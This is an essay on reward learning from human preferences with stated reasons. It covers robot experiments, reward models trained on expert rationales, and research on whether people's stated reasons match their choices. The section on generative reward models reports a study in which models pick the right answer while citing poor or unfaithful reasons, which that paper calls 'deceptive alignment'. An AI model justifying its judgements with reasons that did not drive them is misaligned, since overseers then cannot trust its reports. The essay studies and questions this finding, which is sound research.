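The simpler use of reasons, adapted from the pragmatic feature preferences of Peng and colleagues, adds a loss that makes $\phi\cdot\psi$ higher for the preferred trajectory but does not constrain the rest of the reward. Since $r_{\parallel}$ is $\phi\cdot\psi$ times a constant for each task and reason, this loss is close to the first term of ReCouPLe. Most of ReCouPLe's advantage must therefore come from restricting what else can explain the choice. Removing that restriction cut ReCouPLe's average accuracy with swapped colours from 0.872 to 0.726 in the two-task setting.

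ReCouPLe did not score highest on every task. On pulling, in the four-task setting, the strict version scored 0.860, compared with 0.913 for the simpler use of reasons and 0.907 for comparisons without reasons. With only three runs, a gap of five points may be due to chance. The simpler method's score is also odd, because it scored only 0.700 on the same task with the training colours, which should have been easier.

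People would not have to explain every choice. ReCouPLe still scored 0.783 on picking in the two-task setting when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason. The wording of the reasons could also vary. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases, such as "object is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised ReCouPLe's score from 0.820 to 0.867.

More comparisons did not make up for missing reasons. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised the accuracy of joint training without reasons from 0.573 to 0.693, still below the 0.733 that ReCouPLe reached with 200. ReCouPLe itself rose to 0.913 with 2,000. Hwang and colleagues describe the gains of both baselines as marginal and say that they quickly hit a ceiling. That is too strong for the baseline that uses reasons in a simpler way, which rose from 0.620 to 0.760 between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons, although it got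 slightly worse on placing over the same range.

### Where the link comes from

T5 encodes a lot of information about the word "larger" but none about the cubes, and the network that processes the trajectories starts with no connection to language. Suppose the arm learned only to pick up cubes, and the larger one was always red. The network could then encode redness along the direction of "the cube is larger" and still satisfy every term of the loss. In the experiments, the second task linked the phrase to size, because the larger cube in that task was blue.

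The training data therefore contained the evidence to separate size from colour. A learner without reasons failed to use it because it could apply a different rule in each task, and the shared reason pushed it towards a single rule. If this is right, a made-up word might have worked nearly as well as "larger", provided its vector was suitably related to the task descriptions. Comparing the two would show how much the meaning of the reason contributes. The four-task results also suggest that a variety of tasks helps, since with images, adding two tasks raised the score for joint training without reasons from 0.167 to 0.533.

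A second set of experiments used more varied reasons, such as "lifts puck cleanly", for tasks with a puck and sometimes a wall. On a task that was not in the training data, ReCouPLe's two versions scored 0.663 and 0.627, compared with 0.547 without reasons. The test had only 100 pairs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In another test, the background colour was correlated with the preferred trajectory. ReCouPLe again did much better than the baselines when the colours changed, but the two training tasks again had opposite colour schemes.

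A program wrote all the reasons. In the cube tasks, the reasons were always true, and size had always decided the label. In the puck tasks, the program usually named a feature that had contributed a lot to the preference but sometimes named a minor one. All the experiments were simulated, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be unreliable or costly to collect.

### Telling the learner what to ignore

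A language model can connect a person's words to the robot's inputs if somebody has labelled those inputs. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025; a different Hwang), a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state is a list of 19 numbers with known meanings, such as the position of the laptop. When the user demonstrates a path and says "stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o reads the instruction and produces a mask $m$, with 1 for each relevant number and 0 for each irrelevant one.

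The system then learns a reward by inverse reinforcement learning, with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number. If that number is irrelevant, the reward should stay the same, so any change in it adds to the loss.

This would work even for a robot whose demonstrations included only large red boxes and small blue ones. Adding noise to the colour of a large red box creates a large box of another colour, and the penalty discourages any difference in reward between the two. The same idea applies to ties between chatbot answers that differ only in length. Changing only the colour is easy in a list of labelled numbers but much harder in a camera image.

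In simulation, Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that simply gave the reward model the instruction as another input. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero instead worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, because a wrong mask removes information permanently, whereas the demonstrations can outweigh a penalty. On a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The gap between the trajectories that the learned rewards selected and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than with the simpler method, or 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

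Real instructions are often vaguer. If the user only says "stay away", GPT-5 compares her path with the shortest one and guesses what she was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. With these clarified instructions, 70.5% of the numbers that the mask kept were relevant, up from 53.1% with the vague ones. But the mask also kept slightly fewer of the relevant numbers, 88.2% instead of 91.0%. Dropping a relevant number is the more worrying error, because it teaches the robot to ignore something that matters.

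The guess also relies on the demonstration, which may be ambiguous in the same way as the instruction. If the path avoids both the laptop and the person sitting behind it, "stay away" could refer to either. GPT-5 can return several interpretations, but it returned only 1.12 on average. Answering the question "away from what?" would take the user a few seconds.

### Reasons for language reward models

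Pretrained language models already connect words to many features of text, so reasons should be easier for them to use. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) tested this with 12,000 samples and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It found that the models learned more from the same amount of data when the comparisons used to train them included reasons.

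Generative reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model can choose correctly for poor reasons. In one example, the user asked for advertisements under 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same answer as a human expert. The expert had noticed that the other answer left out the product's name and broke the character limit. OpenAI's o3 listed both faults, but o3-mini cited the better answer's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters".

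To measure this, Wang and colleagues split experts' written explanations into separate points and counted how many of them a model also gave. The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the points. They then trained reward models in two ways. One set earned a reward for every correct choice. The other also earned rewards only for correct choices, but the size of each reward depended on how well the model's reasons matched the expert's. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the larger of two base models.

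| Measure | Choices only | Choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Score of a chat model trained with the reward model, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Score of the same chat model, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |

Training the reward model on choices alone made its reasons worse. The share of expert points it matched fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the proportion of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When it was trained on both choices and reasons, the share of matched points rose to 0.37 and the proportion of reasons without a comparison was close to zero. On creative writing, which different people judged, training on both raised the share of matched points only from the untrained model's 0.24 to 0.25. Rewarding reasons alone did not work either, because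 the model then made choices that contradicted its own reasons.

Wang and colleagues call a right choice with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their results can be explained without an intention to deceive. A choice between two answers is easy to get right by accident. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct answers to mathematics problems almost never came with invalid reasoning, while correct preference judgements often came with wrong critiques. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one.

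These results are better evidence that human reasons help than the robot experiments are, because people wrote the reasons. They show that the model learned to write the reasons that experts write, but not that those reasons determine its choice. The reasons experts write may not determine their own choices either.

### Whether people know their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

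In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon". They were then more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the target words rose from 10% to 20% of answers. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer their reasons from general ideas about what would cause such a choice. If so, a stated reason will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. Someone who says they chose a box for storing toys "because it is larger" is probably right, since size is a noticeable and plausible cause. But someone who prefers a chatbot's answer because it is longer may say instead that it is more thorough. Asking for reasons would then not reveal the kind of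 bias that developers most want to find.

If this explanation is right, reasons may also contain less new information than they appear to. In one study, readers of a passage from a novel said that certain details had increased its emotional impact, although the details had no such effect. People who read a version without those details predicted that adding them would increase the impact. A language model that can predict what people usually find plausible might produce the same reasons without anyone being asked, except where people's goals differ.

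The studies do not show that stated reasons are usually wrong. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations where they expected people to make mistakes, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. The stocking study also shows an error only across the group, so it cannot identify which shoppers chose by position. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarised the debate about introspection had become.

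Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual errors. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of suspicion, they detected at most 26% of the swaps.

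The reasons people gave for faces they had not chosen were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for faces they had chosen. Some people described features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features could not have caused the choice. Others described features that only the original face had. One participant, looking at a solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled. People can therefore remember something about their real choice without noticing the swap, and a listener cannot easily tell which kind of reason they are giving.

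*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the trick with chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs, and for four of those pairs, the page that asked them to explain their choice showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

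Many of these people may not have had a strong preference. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also saw just one answer while explaining their choice. Keeping both answers in view would make a swap easier to notice, and ordinary annotation pages do not secretly swap answers. The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they did not make, but not how often they do so in normal work.

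### Which one to follow

A stated reason may be useful even if it did not cause the choice, because it may express what the person endorses. Suppose a shopper takes the stockings on the right because of their position, but says she wanted the finest knit. A robot that shops for her should look for a fine knit, and she would be annoyed if it always took the pair on the right. Her reason is a better guide to what she wants than her choices are, even though her choices better predict what she will pick.

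I think a learner should follow the reason when the two conflict, as long as it is true of the options and the person stands by it. A reason can be wrong about the cause and still describe the options correctly. If redness attracted her to the large red box but she says "because it is larger", the learner can safely connect the word to size, because the box is larger. The shopper's reason is wrong in a more harmful way, because all the stockings had the same knit. ReCouPLe would require "finest knit" to explain her whole preference, and could connect the phrase to the right-hand side of the table.

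Engineers could check whether she stands by her reason by showing her a large blue box and a small red one. If she takes the red one, they can point out the conflict and ask whether the choice was a mistake. The learner should follow her reason if she says it was, and her choice if she decides that she does like red boxes. This check matters most when a reason sounds respectable. Someone may say that she values careful driving but prefer the faster car every time, and it would be wrong to assume that her stated value is her deeper preference.

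A person's choices should count for more when she cannot explain them, as with a preference for a relaxed driving style. A learner that attributed every choice to a stated reason would lose the information in those choices. The looser version of ReCouPLe suits these cases better because it allows for influences other than the stated reason.

Sometimes an annotator may have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations are answers people make up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If an annotator has no real opinion, her reason would add detail to a judgement she might reverse the next day.

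What people endorse can also depend on how they are asked. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people defended moral positions opposite to the ones they had just given, and in which swapping the face a person had chosen for another influenced that person's later choices. Wu suggests, among other remedies, asking people to state their criteria before they choose. They then cannot invent criteria to fit the choice, and if they choose against their stated criteria, the conflict is visible while both options are still on the screen.
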